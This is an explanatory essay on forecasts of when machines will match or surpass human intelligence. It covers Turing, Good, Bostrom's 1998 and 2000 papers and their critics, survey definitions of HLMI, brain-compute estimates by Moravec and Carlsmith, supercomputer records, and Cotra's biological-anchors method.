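# Whether and when machines will match and surpass human intelligence: the arguments and the expert estimates

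## What is claimed and what counts as human level

Human-level machine intelligence broadly means a machine that matches people across intellectual work. Such a machine could learn a new subject, draft a contract, find the flaw in a proof and plan the next week, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Researchers have argued for about seventy-five years over whether and when anyone could build one, and what would follow. Their estimates range from the next few years to well into the next century, and some people say it will never happen. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, but some of it comes from people answering different questions.

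The modern debate starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. That is a fairly low bar, and he expected a harder test to take much longer to pass. On BBC radio in 1952, he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A year earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk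 for a radio discussion programme, he had thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He also called the prospect of such machines remote but "not astronomically remote", according to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), and added that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied the argument that many later writers begin from. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

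### Four claims

People who say that machines will overtake us are usually making several claims at once:

1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible.
2. People will in fact build it.
3. Machines will go on to surpass people.
4. This will happen by some stated date.

The usual argument that machines could match human intelligence is that human brains are physical things and produce it, so at least one physical arrangement can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes nearly this argument in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), where he takes the existence of human minds as evidence that the software problem has a solution in principle. Some critics reject the argument because they think brains do something that no digital computer can. Others could accept it and still doubt that such a machine will ever be built, just as a person can grant that a crewed voyage to another star breaks no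 known law of physics and doubt that anyone will ever make the trip. Bostrom allows that the software problem could be too difficult for human brains ever to solve. War, lack of money or a decision not to build the machine could also prevent it.

One can just as coherently expect machines to reach human level but doubt that they will quickly surpass people. AI researchers seem to lean somewhat this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them and asked some to suppose that machines could outdo human workers at every task. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after that point, and a 60% chance after thirty years.

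The claim that machines will surpass people doesn't depend on the claims above it if it is made conditional, so even someone who thinks machines can't reach human level can accept it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noted the controversy over whether a machine could equal a human at all, and said that if one could, more intelligent ones would follow shortly.

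Dates are the most fragile part of these claims. If a forecaster names 2000 and is wrong, the error damages the method behind the forecast, and perhaps the forecaster's reputation, but it does not make the machine any less possible. It also matters which event the date refers to. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence, rather than merely human-level machines, came before 2005 or after 2030. He included several routes to it, among them computer networks that "wake up" and people wired closely to computers. Bostrom made a different kind of claim, that nobody has good grounds for dismissing the possibility of greater-than-human machines within fifty years. A person can accept this while thinking the odds are well under a half.

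### What would count as arrival

The most common term today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad human-level ability, but forecasters differ on the details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, defines AGI mainly by measurable performance on tasks. It gives less weight to whether a system pursues goals on its own or transforms the economy, and it warns that other definitions lead to different forecasts. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2035 is therefore hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition.

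The research group AI Impacts has used fixed definitions of two terms in repeated surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without any human help, can do every task better than "human workers" and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything at which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both concern only feasibility, so they can be met even if nobody uses the machines.

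HLMI is a higher bar than its name suggests. No person is good at every task, so a machine that met the definition would be well ahead of any individual human. It would operate better than surgeons and argue better than barristers, and be cheaper than either. This holds whether "human workers" means ordinary workers or the best in each trade, which the definition doesn't specify. Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field, therefore differs from HLMI mostly in the size of its margin over humans. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", is much the same idea as superintelligence.

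Surgery, one of the four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about by name, shows how the definitions differ. A surgeon reads scans, decides whether to operate, explains the risks, performs the operation, deals with unexpected bleeding, and visits the ward afterwards. Suppose a machine could read, decide and explain better and more cheaply than any surgeon but had no hands. If human level covers only intellectual work, the machine would have reached it as far as surgery is concerned. Turing had this kind of standard in view when he hoped that machines would compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields". The machine would not meet the HLMI standard for surgery, which also includes physical tasks such as cutting and stitching. If it also had robotic arms that beat human hands at every step, surgery would no longer be an obstacle to HLMI, though other tasks might be.

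If a machine can do all of a surgeon's tasks, it has presumably automated the surgeon's job too, since it is hard to say what the job contains besides its tasks. But people who hear the word "job" may also think of taking charge of a patient from the first consultation to discharge, noticing on the third day that the plan was wrong, and answering for the outcome. Strictly, these are tasks too, but they don't come to mind when people are asked about tasks one at a time. If the law still required a human surgeon in every theatre, that would not affect whether HLMI or FAOL had been reached, but a definition of AGI tied to economic change would not yet be met.

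The survey answers depend heavily on which definition is used. Grace and colleagues point out that reaching high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems either to imply full automation of labor (FAOL) or to bring it close. Their respondents nonetheless gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but one of their suggestions is that people read FAOL as requiring actual adoption, against the instructions. That mistake is evidently easy to make, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

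### What a median date means

Careful forecasters usually spread their belief over many years rather than choosing one, and this spread is a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 assigns the following probabilities to when HLMI will arrive (the numbers are invented).

| When HLMI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 35% |
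| 2041–2050 | 15% | 50% |
| 2051–2100 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2100, or never | 25% | 100% |

Her median date is 2050, which means she sees a 50% chance of human-level AI by then, not that 2050 is the most likely year. She gives each year of the 2030s about 3% and each year of the 2040s only 1.5%, so if she had to bet on a decade, she would pick the 2030s. She also gives a 25% chance that human-level AI won't arrive this century. An average date would be no use to her because it can't account for the possibility that it never arrives.

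A second forecaster might be certain that HLMI will arrive between 2046 and 2055, with every year equally likely. His median is also 2050, but he gives no chance of arrival by 2040, while the first forecaster gives 35%. That difference should matter much more than the shared median to anyone making plans for 2040.

Surveys combine individual forecasts in different ways. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median for the 50% chance is the middle year when all the experts' answers are put in order. If three people answer 2035, 2050 and 2110, the median is 2050, while the average is 2065 because the one late answer raises it. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the respondents' whole probability distributions. Their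 combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A headline that researchers "predict 2047" leaves out the 10% chance by 2027 and the assumption, which respondents were told to make, that science would continue without major disruption.

### Units of computing power

Many of the arguments about dates depend on how much computing a brain does and how fast computers are catching up. Older writers measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. Bostrom put the speed of a good personal computer in 2000 at about a thousand MIPS, or a billion instructions per second.

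Newer work measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 0.42. The unit is used both for speed (FLOP per second) and for a total amount of computation. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for thirty days does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The total used to train an AI model is called its training compute. MIPS and FLOP have no fixed conversion rate, because some instructions involve no arithmetic and others perform many operations at once.

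Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Today the law usually refers to a doubling about every two years. Writers often use the name for growth in computing speed as well, which rose along with transistor density for decades. Bostrom, who says he uses it in this broader sense, put the doubling time of computing power over the previous half century at eighteen months to two years. He also stressed that the law is only an observed regularity and could fail at any time, although it had held through several changes of technology, from relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

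A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If it is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. A small disagreement about T can therefore become a large one about dates. For example, growth by a factor of a million takes about twenty doublings, which is forty years if each takes two years and thirty if each takes eighteen months. The same arithmetic applies to anything that grows by a steady percentage, and forecasters now use it for training compute and for what they call the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

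None of these units measures intelligence, and the abilities of existing systems are too uneven to express as a single number. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), described systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, or recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. Models have improved quickly since then, and some of those weaknesses may be gone by late 2026, but a machine can still be far better than most people at one part of a job and unreliable at another.

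## Bostrom's argument of 2000 that machines will outsmart humans

Bostrom wrote *When Machines Outsmart Humans* in 1999 and dated it 2000, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2003 with five commentaries. In six pages he sets out what a human-level machine would need, judges how far along each part is, and describes what he expects to happen after someone builds one.

Artificial intelligence had a poor reputation in 2000, and Bostrom himself called its record "littered with broken promises". After half a century of computers, nobody had built a machine with the general intelligence that people have. But he thought that failed predictions and the frightening nature of the prospect were both bad reasons to conclude that nobody ever would. He considered it at least as unwarranted to assume that such machines are impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. Anyone who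 describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level machines is therefore making a big assumption.

Bostrom concluded that there was "currently no warrant for dismissing the possibility" that people would build "machines with greater-than-human intelligence" within fifty years. He added that the possibility deserved serious attention and that such machines would affect almost every part of human life.

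This is a modest claim about what people could rule out on the evidence of 2000, and it is compatible with quite low odds. Bostrom later put it more strongly in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), his reply to the commentators, where he said he had defended the claim that "substantial probability should be assigned" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. The reasoning in the original paper supports the modest claim much better than the strong one, mainly because he had so little evidence about software.

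### Input and output, hardware, software

A human-level machine needs input and output devices, a fast enough computer, and the right program. Bostrom treated the devices as trivial, since video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed.

For hardware, Bostrom assumed that processing speed would be a limit before memory was. Typical estimates of the brain's processing power ran from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (million instructions per second). The best supercomputer he knew of managed about 10 million MIPS, which was a tenth of the lowest estimate and a ten-thousandth of the highest. He also used these numbers to explain AI's earlier failures, arguing that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s could not have succeeded whatever programs they wrote, because their computers had less processing power than a cockroach.

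To get a date, he started from a machine that IBM had only just decided to build. Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, reported that IBM was putting $100 million and five years into Blue Gene, a computer meant to perform more than a quadrillion operations per second. That is a billion MIPS, and Bostrom expected it around 2005. From there he assumed that speed would double every two years, which he considered conservative:

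- 100 billion MIPS ÷ 1 billion MIPS = 100
- log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings
- 6.6 doublings × 2 years ≈ 13 years
- 2005 + 13 years = 2018

Bostrom therefore stated that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate "before 2019". He allowed a few more years for AI researchers to get access to machines that fast.

Bostrom said that the exact numbers don't matter much, and within his calculation he was right. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than the upper estimate, that adds ten doublings and moves the date to about 2038. The date would move past 2050 only if the upper estimate were too low by a factor of roughly fifty thousand. But this assumes that the doubling continues, and he had been more cautious about that in an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond the next fifteen years.

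Bostrom's starting point was also optimistic. Going from 10 million MIPS in 1999 to a billion in 2005 means doubling about every eleven months, much faster than the rate he used afterwards. If he had started from the best existing machine and assumed that speed doubled every two years throughout, he would have reached the upper estimate around 2026. That is still well before 2050, so his conclusion is unaffected, but the year he gave depended on IBM keeping to its schedule.

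Bostrom acknowledged that software was the hard part. He described two ways people might produce it and gave general reasons to think each could work.

One approach Bostrom considered was to find out how the brain works and copy its methods. Computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information, was then about fifteen years old. Researchers had fairly good models of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process sight, and were working out how experience changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Engineers had built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea that did the same things as the biological ones. Nobody was close to understanding higher thought, but Bostrom hoped that wouldn't be necessary. If programmers could reproduce the brain's low-level mechanisms and overall layout, they would have a system that could learn as a toddler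 does, and people could then educate it. He thought earlier researchers' attempts to write adult intelligence into programs by hand had failed.

The other route, which he called more "science-fiction-like", was to copy one particular brain. Tiny machines would take apart a frozen or vitrified brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse. A computer could then simulate the whole network, using that map and knowledge of how each type of neuron behaves. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. But this would require molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things to atomic precision, which nobody had.

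He also allowed for "other ways that we have not yet thought of", which might be faster. He did not estimate how long any of this would take, and thought rigorous predictions were impossible. He pointed out that this was just as true for people who felt sure that the problem would take a very long time. A person who has no idea how long a problem will take can't rule out fifty years, so his point is fair and is enough for the modest conclusion. But this ignorance gives no reason to call the probability substantial. He calculated the hardware date, but relied only on a judgement of plausibility for the software.

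### What he thought would follow

Bostrom drew four consequences. The simplest is that people could copy artificial minds. Training another surgeon takes many years, but once one machine intelligence exists, a second costs little more than the computer it runs on, so there could soon be a great many of them.

Bostrom also expected machines to pass quickly beyond human level. If hardware still doubled in speed every two years, it would become 128 times as fast in fourteen years, which is how he gets machines that think "more than a hundred times more rapidly" than people. A machine that thought like a person but 128 times as fast would do a year's work in about three days. He expected people to improve the software as well, which would shorten the period in which humans and machines are roughly matched.

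This consequence matters most to the argument, because Bostrom's case for hardware and software covers only human-level machines, and he concludes that machines will surpass humans. He needs the step between the two to be short enough to fit within the fifty years. For machines a hundred times faster than people to exist by 2050 through hardware improvements alone, human-level machines would have to arrive by about 2036. If twice as fast is enough, they could arrive as late as 2048.

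Bostrom also expected technology in general to speed up, because cleverer machines would do better research, including research on their own successors. He mentioned that this could lead to a runaway feedback loop or to diminishing returns, and saw no clear way to tell which would happen. Finally, he argued that general-purpose machines would be more than tools because they could take initiative and make plans. He thought people might therefore regard them as persons, and economists might count them as labour instead of capital.

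### The exchange in *Futures*

Bostrom quoted the commentators' main objections in his reply and answered each one. Much of the exchange was about whether such machines would matter or be welcome, but some of it is relevant to when they might arrive.

Jerry Ravetz raised the objection that bears most on when machines will match people. He thought that anyone familiar with how information technology malfunctions would soon give up fantasies of computers that just get smarter and smarter. Bostrom took him to mean that programs become bulkier and buggier as they grow, so that the added complexity cancels the gains from faster machines, a view he also found in Jaron Lanier's recent writings. If this is right, the hardware calculation is a very poor guide to the date. Bostrom replied that the objection applies at best to hand-written AI, which tends to stop working altogether when something is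 slightly wrong. Brains work well in most circumstances even though their parts are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly organised, so a program modelled on the brain could tolerate errors too. This is a good answer if people can build such a program, but the objection had put that in doubt.

Ellen Jenkins agreed that the scenario deserved attention but rejected the probability Bostrom gave it. She accused him of confusing progress towards the immediate, plausible goals of AI with progress towards autonomous, "hyper-intelligent beings". Bostrom answered that he knew most AI research had smaller aims and that his argument didn't assume otherwise, which is true of the argument as he wrote it. Her observation should still affect the estimated date, because fifty years in which hardly anyone works on a problem produce much less progress than fifty years of concentrated effort. Bostrom did not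 say how much effort he was counting on.

Bostrom's claim that input and output are trivial astonished Jenkins most. In her view, he was treating signal processing as equivalent to human experience, with its culture and emotion. Bostrom denied this and pointed to people with severe sensory or motor deficits. Many of them develop normal minds, even though they exchange far less information with the world than a computer can already receive through cameras and microphones. His reply is persuasive for intellectual work, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a machine to stitch a wound. Input and output may therefore be an obstacle under a definition that includes physical tasks, as the definition of HLMI does.

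She also objected that he measured intelligence by processing power. He replied that he had used processing power only to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human thought, and that intelligence would also depend on software. She complained that he ignored emotion, and he answered that a machine copied from the brain would have whatever emotional machinery it needed to work at a human level. He dismissed her suggestion that humans might differ from machines in being able to "just be", writing that several gadgets in a box under his bed did exactly that. He conceded that "outsmart" was an unfortunate word for the title, since it suggests machines plotting against people.

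By Bostrom's account, Steve Fuller accepted the claim about timing but doubted its importance. Fuller held that history depends on knowledge that reaches "a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people", so brilliant machines would matter only if ordinary middle-class people could get hold of them. Bostrom replied that copies would be cheap, and that even a few such machines could have large effects through what they invented. Fuller also doubted that the methods built into these machines would solve new problems. This objection bears on timing, because a machine that can only do familiar things faster has not reached human level. Bostrom again answered that the machine would copy the brain's methods, and so would handle new problems at least as well as people do.

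The other two commentators said little about when machines would outsmart humans. Graham Molitor seemed to accept the main claims but noted that there were already faster supercomputers than the one in the paper. Bostrom explained that he had written it in 1999 and that computers had since sped up as Moore's law predicted. Rakesh Kapoor thought AI undesirable, calling it "value-less and soul-less", and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to demand that a new technology solve poverty, climate change and war before welcoming it, because even slight help with one of them would be hugely valuable. Kapoor's objection could affect the date only if enough people shared it to slow the work down.

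### The earlier and bolder paper

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom had set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. He used the same range for the brain, 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, but assumed that computing power doubled every twelve or eighteen months. At that rate, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Leading AI laboratories might then need up to ten more years to get machines of that speed. Adding ten years to the latest date gives 2034, roughly the end of the period he predicted.

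He also put a date on software, which he declined to do in the later paper. As "a wild guess", he thought neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in fifteen years, by 2012. He thought there might be fairly little to learn, because the cortex seemed quite flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. So he expected a few learning rules, a modest amount of initial structure and plenty of experience to account for most of what the adult cortex can do. If every mental ability instead depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, he thought copying the brain would be hopeless for a long time.

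The 1998 paper also explains more fully why earlier AI had stalled. Bostrom quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that AI research budgets fell as fast as computer prices for decades. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s, and for most of that time they had about 1 MIPS of computing power. If so, the long stagnation is weak evidence of what would happen once researchers had faster machines.

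Bostrom expected people to want machines smarter than humans, because every improvement along the way would make money and armies would want it too. He thought serious political resistance was conceivable only when machines were near human level, and that it would probably fail.

He added four postscripts over the next decade. In 2000 he thought that hardware was somewhat ahead of schedule, largely because of IBM's plans for Blue Gene. In 2005 he reported that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed the lower estimate of the brain's processing power, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

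Readers who had taken the 1998 abstract as a prediction would have seen this as quite a retreat. It brought him close to the 2000 paper's position that people should take the possibility seriously.

### How the premises have held up

Bostrom's hardware forecasts can now be compared with the records of TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The comparison treats one of his operations as one FLOP, which is only roughly right.

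| Speed | When he expected it | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 per second (lower brain figure) | 2004–2008 | By October 2005, Blue Gene/L |
| 10^15 per second | Around 2005 | June 2008, Roadrunner |
| 10^17 per second (upper brain figure) | Before 2019 | June 2018, Summit |

The first petaflop machine (10^15 FLOP per second) came about three years late. TOP500 (2008) listed Roadrunner, another IBM computer, at 1.026 petaflops, and Blue Gene/L at less than half that. TOP500 (2018) listed Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at 122.3 petaflops, which passed the upper figure for the brain just within Bostrom's deadline. He was right partly because two errors cancelled out. The petaflop machine was late, but speed then doubled about every seventeen months, faster than the two years he had assumed. Since 2018 the leading machines have doubled in speed about every twenty-three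 months. TOP500 (2026) listed LineShine, in Shenzhen, as the leader in November 2026, at 2.198 exaflops, or about twenty-two times the upper figure.

These speeds come from Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations, and other tests give very different results. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) also gives results for HPCG, a benchmark closer to the way data-heavy programs run. On HPCG, LineShine reaches only 22 petaflops, less than a quarter of the upper brain figure. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic, the American machine El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops, 167 times the upper brain figure. So one can safely say only that computers have reached the range Bostrom gave for the brain, and on most measures have gone well past the top of it.

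Nobody had a human-level machine in 2005, when Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower figure, or in 2018, when Summit was switched on. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who never claimed that fast hardware would be enough. But his hardware calculation gave at best an earliest date, because the actual date depended on software, for which he had no calculation.

The systems that now win gold medals on mathematical olympiad questions are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and they did not come from either of Bostrom's routes. Nobody has scanned and emulated a human brain, and neuroscientists did not supply the brain's learning rules in 2012. A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. During training on text, the network predicts the next word of a passage. The program compares the prediction with the actual word, uses backpropagation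 to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this an immense number of times, and developers then train the network further on particular tasks and on people's judgements of its answers.

In 1998 Bostrom had considered backpropagation and doubted that it would be enough. He thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. The method also requires a measure of how far off each output was, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside narrow tasks. For language, ordinary text turned out to supply it, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. So the successful method was hardly one that nobody had thought of, since it was the standard method of the day, run at a scale he did not expect to work.

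One could argue that Bostrom was half right about copying the brain. Neural networks take their basic idea from neurons, and he correctly expected success to come from systems that learn, with programmers writing in very little of the knowledge by hand. But he called backpropagation biologically unrealistic, and the people who built these systems did not need a map of the cortex. Ravetz's worry about increasingly tangled code has also mattered less than it might have, because nobody writes a network's abilities line by line.

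Bostrom's modest conclusion still holds. It required only that some route to machines that outsmart humans be open, and he had left room for one he did not describe. In 2000 it would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole idea because neither brain-copying nor nanotechnology looked close. His stronger claim, that the probability was substantial, has less support. It looks more plausible now than it did in 2000, but because of what researchers later achieved with trained networks rather than for the reasons he gave.

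The change of route also weakens Bostrom's argument. A faithful copy of a human brain would reach human level because it would do whatever the brain does. Bostrom relied on this when he told Fuller that the machines would cope with new problems and told Jenkins that they would have whatever emotion contributes to thought. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained on text, whose abilities may stay uneven or stop improving short of human level. Fuller's doubt about genuinely new problems is therefore still open for the machines that people have built, and only testing them on such problems can settle it.

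## From the brain's computing power to a date

Bostrom based his hardware dates on a method that forecasters have used for decades. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, extend the past growth of computer speed until it reaches that amount, and read off the year. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Forecasters also have to decide which computers count, since the world's fastest machine reaches any given speed long before one that an ordinary employer could afford. More recent forecasters use the total computation needed to train a machine instead of the brain's speed, which can move the date by decades.

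### How fast is a brain?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had written vision programs that do a similar job. The retina is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres, each carrying information about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec judged that the retina gets through about ten images a second, and he knew that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

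- 1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

The scaling step is the weakest, because it treats the whole brain as if it were made of retina. Moravec scaled by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would have meant multiplying by only 1,000, giving 1 million MIPS.

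Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were a three-hundredth, the same reasoning would make the brain ten times as fast as he estimated.

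Bostrom's 1998 paper has a different calculation for the upper end of its range. He counted the signals that pass between neurons:

- 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations a second, and thought that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

Moravec's figure is a thousand times smaller than Bostrom's because he counted only the work needed to reproduce the retina's output, whereas Bostrom counted every signal at every synapse, whether or not it affected the result. Moravec's total allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he assumed efficient programs that would each do the job of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom found such savings plausible, because large pools of neurons often have to fire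 together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a program could compute the shared signal once. But he noted that people might learn to write such programs only after they had built a whole brain neuron by neuron, in which case the lower figure would not help them build the first one.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published a much fuller study, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be. A simple version of the calculation assumes about 10^15 synapses, each passing on about one signal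 per second, and about one FLOP per signal. Bostrom's estimate differs mainly because he assumed a firing rate of a hundred per second.

Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He also used physics to estimate an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature uses at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more FLOP per second than that. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he put the chance that matching the brain would require more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

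He cautioned that his range doesn't rule out matching the brain with less computing power, because it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that nobody could manage with less. He also assumed plenty of memory and fast connections, which real computers may lack, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Most importantly, he did not try to estimate how hard it would be to write or train the software.

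### Whose computer counts

Moravec thought in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it in about a decade. He didn't expect human-level machines then, because nobody would use a computer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected them only when the price of that much computing fell to about $1,000. Ordinary personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, as Moravec noted in *Power and Presence* (1998), so they had to become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings. A doubling every year would get them there in 2017, and one every eighteen months in 2027, and Moravec predicted the 2020s. His hardware forecast was quite good, since by 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP per second.

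The date depends about as much on the choice of $1,000 as on the neuroscience. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, pointed out that a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about a million dollars. A buyer would therefore pay a thousand times Moravec's price, which moves the date more than a decade earlier. She then combined 2015 prices with several published estimates of the brain's computing power. With Moravec's estimate, an hour of brain-equivalent computing cost about $3, so the hardware had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. With the most demanding estimate, which assumes a simulation must include the brain's chemistry, an hour cost about a trillion dollars, and the hardware would become cheaper than that worker in 2055.

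### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates concern the speed needed to run a mind already built. Today's developers build their systems by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones the robots carried, and then to copy the results into every robot. But he based his date on the power of the computer inside the robot. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, was fast enough to run a mind even if it required the highest speed in Carlsmith's range. But nobody had built such a mind, and training a model of that size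 could have taken Fugaku hundreds of thousands of years.

Estimating the computation needed for training partly answers the objection that hardware forecasts leave out software. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. If a forecaster can estimate how much training a human-level system needs, that estimate already includes some of the difficulty of developing the software.

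### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind. When Cotra (2020) announced her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors.

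**Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). If machines learned as efficiently as children, that might be enough to train a transformative model. Cotra thought this estimate far too low, because engineers often fall well short of nature's efficiency and because researchers already using that much computation would probably have noticed such a model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary of her draft, puts her adjusted median at about 10^28 FLOP.

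**Neural network.** Cotra assumed a model that runs at roughly the brain's speed and has the proportions of existing neural networks. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave the model 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and so about 10^15 adjustable weights. She then used past experiments on how data requirements grow with network size to estimate that training would take about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the effective horizon length in seconds, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine sees the result of a bet in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Nobody knows what H should be for a transformative model, so Cotra used three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, from there to about 12 days, and from there to about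 32 years.

**Genome.** The human genome has room for about 7.5 × 10^8 weights, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Perhaps researchers could search for a compact recipe for growing a brain, as natural selection did. Each recipe would take years to test, and the estimated computation for the whole search was about 10^33 FLOP. Alexander found this estimate hard to take seriously because one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

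The **evolution** estimate covers the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 of them alive at any time. Cotra treated them all as nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber all other animals, at about 10^5 FLOP per second each. Multiplying these figures gives about 10^41 FLOP.
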